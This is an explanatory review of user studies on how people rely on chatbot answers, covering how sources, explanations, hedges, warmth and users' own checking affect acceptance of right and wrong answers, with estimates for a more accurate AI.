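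Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, and 45 opened one on all four questions that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. When Theta was right, the figures were 82% and 75%. People chose whether to click, so some of this difference may reflect how careful they already were. Even those who opened a source usually kept Theta's wrong answer, although the sources tended to contain accurate information.

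The links in this experiment were real and relevant, which users can't take for granted. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, cites research in which citations raised trust even when they had nothing to do with the answer. Bad links could therefore lead the many people who never open them to rely more on wrong answers. In the paper's own pilot, six participants opened the source for 70% of answers with a hedge and 30% of those without one. The sample was small, but the pattern fits the idea that hedges work by prompting people to check.

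An explanation can also help by revealing an error. Theta wrongly answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, or about half. Three of its 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with these explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations.

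This is weaker evidence than the result for sources, because the researchers didn't plant the contradictions. They occurred in only three questions, whose wrong answers may have been less convincing for other reasons. No right answer contained a contradiction, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would reject a right answer because of a minor contradiction. Seven in ten people accepted an answer that its own explanation disproved, which suggests that many didn't read the explanation closely. Software that highlights contradictions might help them, but it wouldn't flag a false answer with a consistent explanation.

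### Who checks and what they gain

People can also check answers without being told to. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 and a button that opened a web search. Three of the chatbot's answers were right and three were wrong. A browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person. 82 people visited websites other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check, and people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to. Whether the chatbot's answer was wrong had no detectable effect on checking.

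Visiting more websites didn't make people more accurate either. This may reflect the choice of questions more than the value of web searches in general. The researchers had looked for questions that confuse chatbots because sources conflict. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but many sources name elephants because a 2006 study of Asian elephants is better known. Someone who found one of those sources would have seen the chatbot's wrong answer confirmed.

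People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, but they were no more accurate on the questions for which they used those tools more than usual. People who ask a second AI may simply be more accurate anyway, so the result doesn't show that a second opinion improves an answer.

Asking the same chatbot again seems to change few people's answers. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then had them try the same questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. People kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Checking sources helped some of them. One participant accepted a calculation about grains of rice on a Go board until a source showed that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong.

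Yazan and colleagues also varied the chatbot's warmth. The warm version opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. It roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer, and the researchers conclude that warmth increases over-reliance. But the warm version also raised the odds of agreeing with a right answer by nearly as much, about 93%. The first result was narrowly statistically significant and the second narrowly missed significance, but that doesn't show that the two effects differ. Across all answers, the effect of warmth on agreement could have been due to chance. If warmth had any effect, it probably made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong.

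Trust in chatbots had the same two-sided effect. People who trusted chatbots more accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, while people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot accepted fewer of both. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about chatbots chose the correct answer more often when the chatbot was wrong, and did not do clearly worse when it was right. But they weren't clearly less likely to accept its wrong answers, so their advantage may have come from choosing better among the other three options after rejecting the chatbot's.

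These participants had all agreed to install software that tracked their browsing. Most people who started the survey dropped out when they learned about the software, so those who stayed may check either more or less often than the general public.

### The same aids with a more accurate model

In the experiments on hedges and sources, the AI was wrong half the time, so people gained a lot from rejecting its answers. The table gives estimates of how many questions people would get right if the AI were right 95% of the time and people treated right and wrong answers as they did in the experiments. The medical and general questions differed in difficulty, so only rows from the same question set are comparable.

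| Questions | Aid | Correct with a 50%-accurate AI | Correct with a 95%-accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | No hedges | 61% | 86% |
| Medical | First-person hedges | 69% | 88% |
| Medical | Impersonal hedges | 64% | 86% |
| Medical | No AI at all | 71% | 77% |
| General | Answer only | 45% | 65% |
| General | Explanation | 48% | 75% |
| General | Sources | 53% | 71% |
| General | Explanation and sources | 52% | 77% |

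When the AI was less accurate, people answered medical questions best without it, but working without it is estimated to be the worst option if the AI is 95% accurate. Explanations would also look better in that case, because they make people more likely to accept right answers, and nearly all of the AI's answers would be right. These estimates are rough, since people would probably trust a 95%-accurate AI more after using it for a while.

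The evidence for helping users tell right answers from wrong ones is strongest for sources, which raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones in a planned analysis. First-person hedges and warnings beside each answer also reduced reliance on wrong answers without reducing trust in right ones, but the evidence for hedges comes from people who could look things up, and the effect of the warnings was small. Explanations without sources mainly raised acceptance of all answers, and warmth may have done the same. Impersonal hedges and a low opinion of the chatbot's ability mainly lowered acceptance of all answers. Whether a general rise or fall in acceptance helps depends on how good the model is and how much people already trust it. A fall, for example, would help someone who trusts a poor model too much but harm someone who already doubts a good one.
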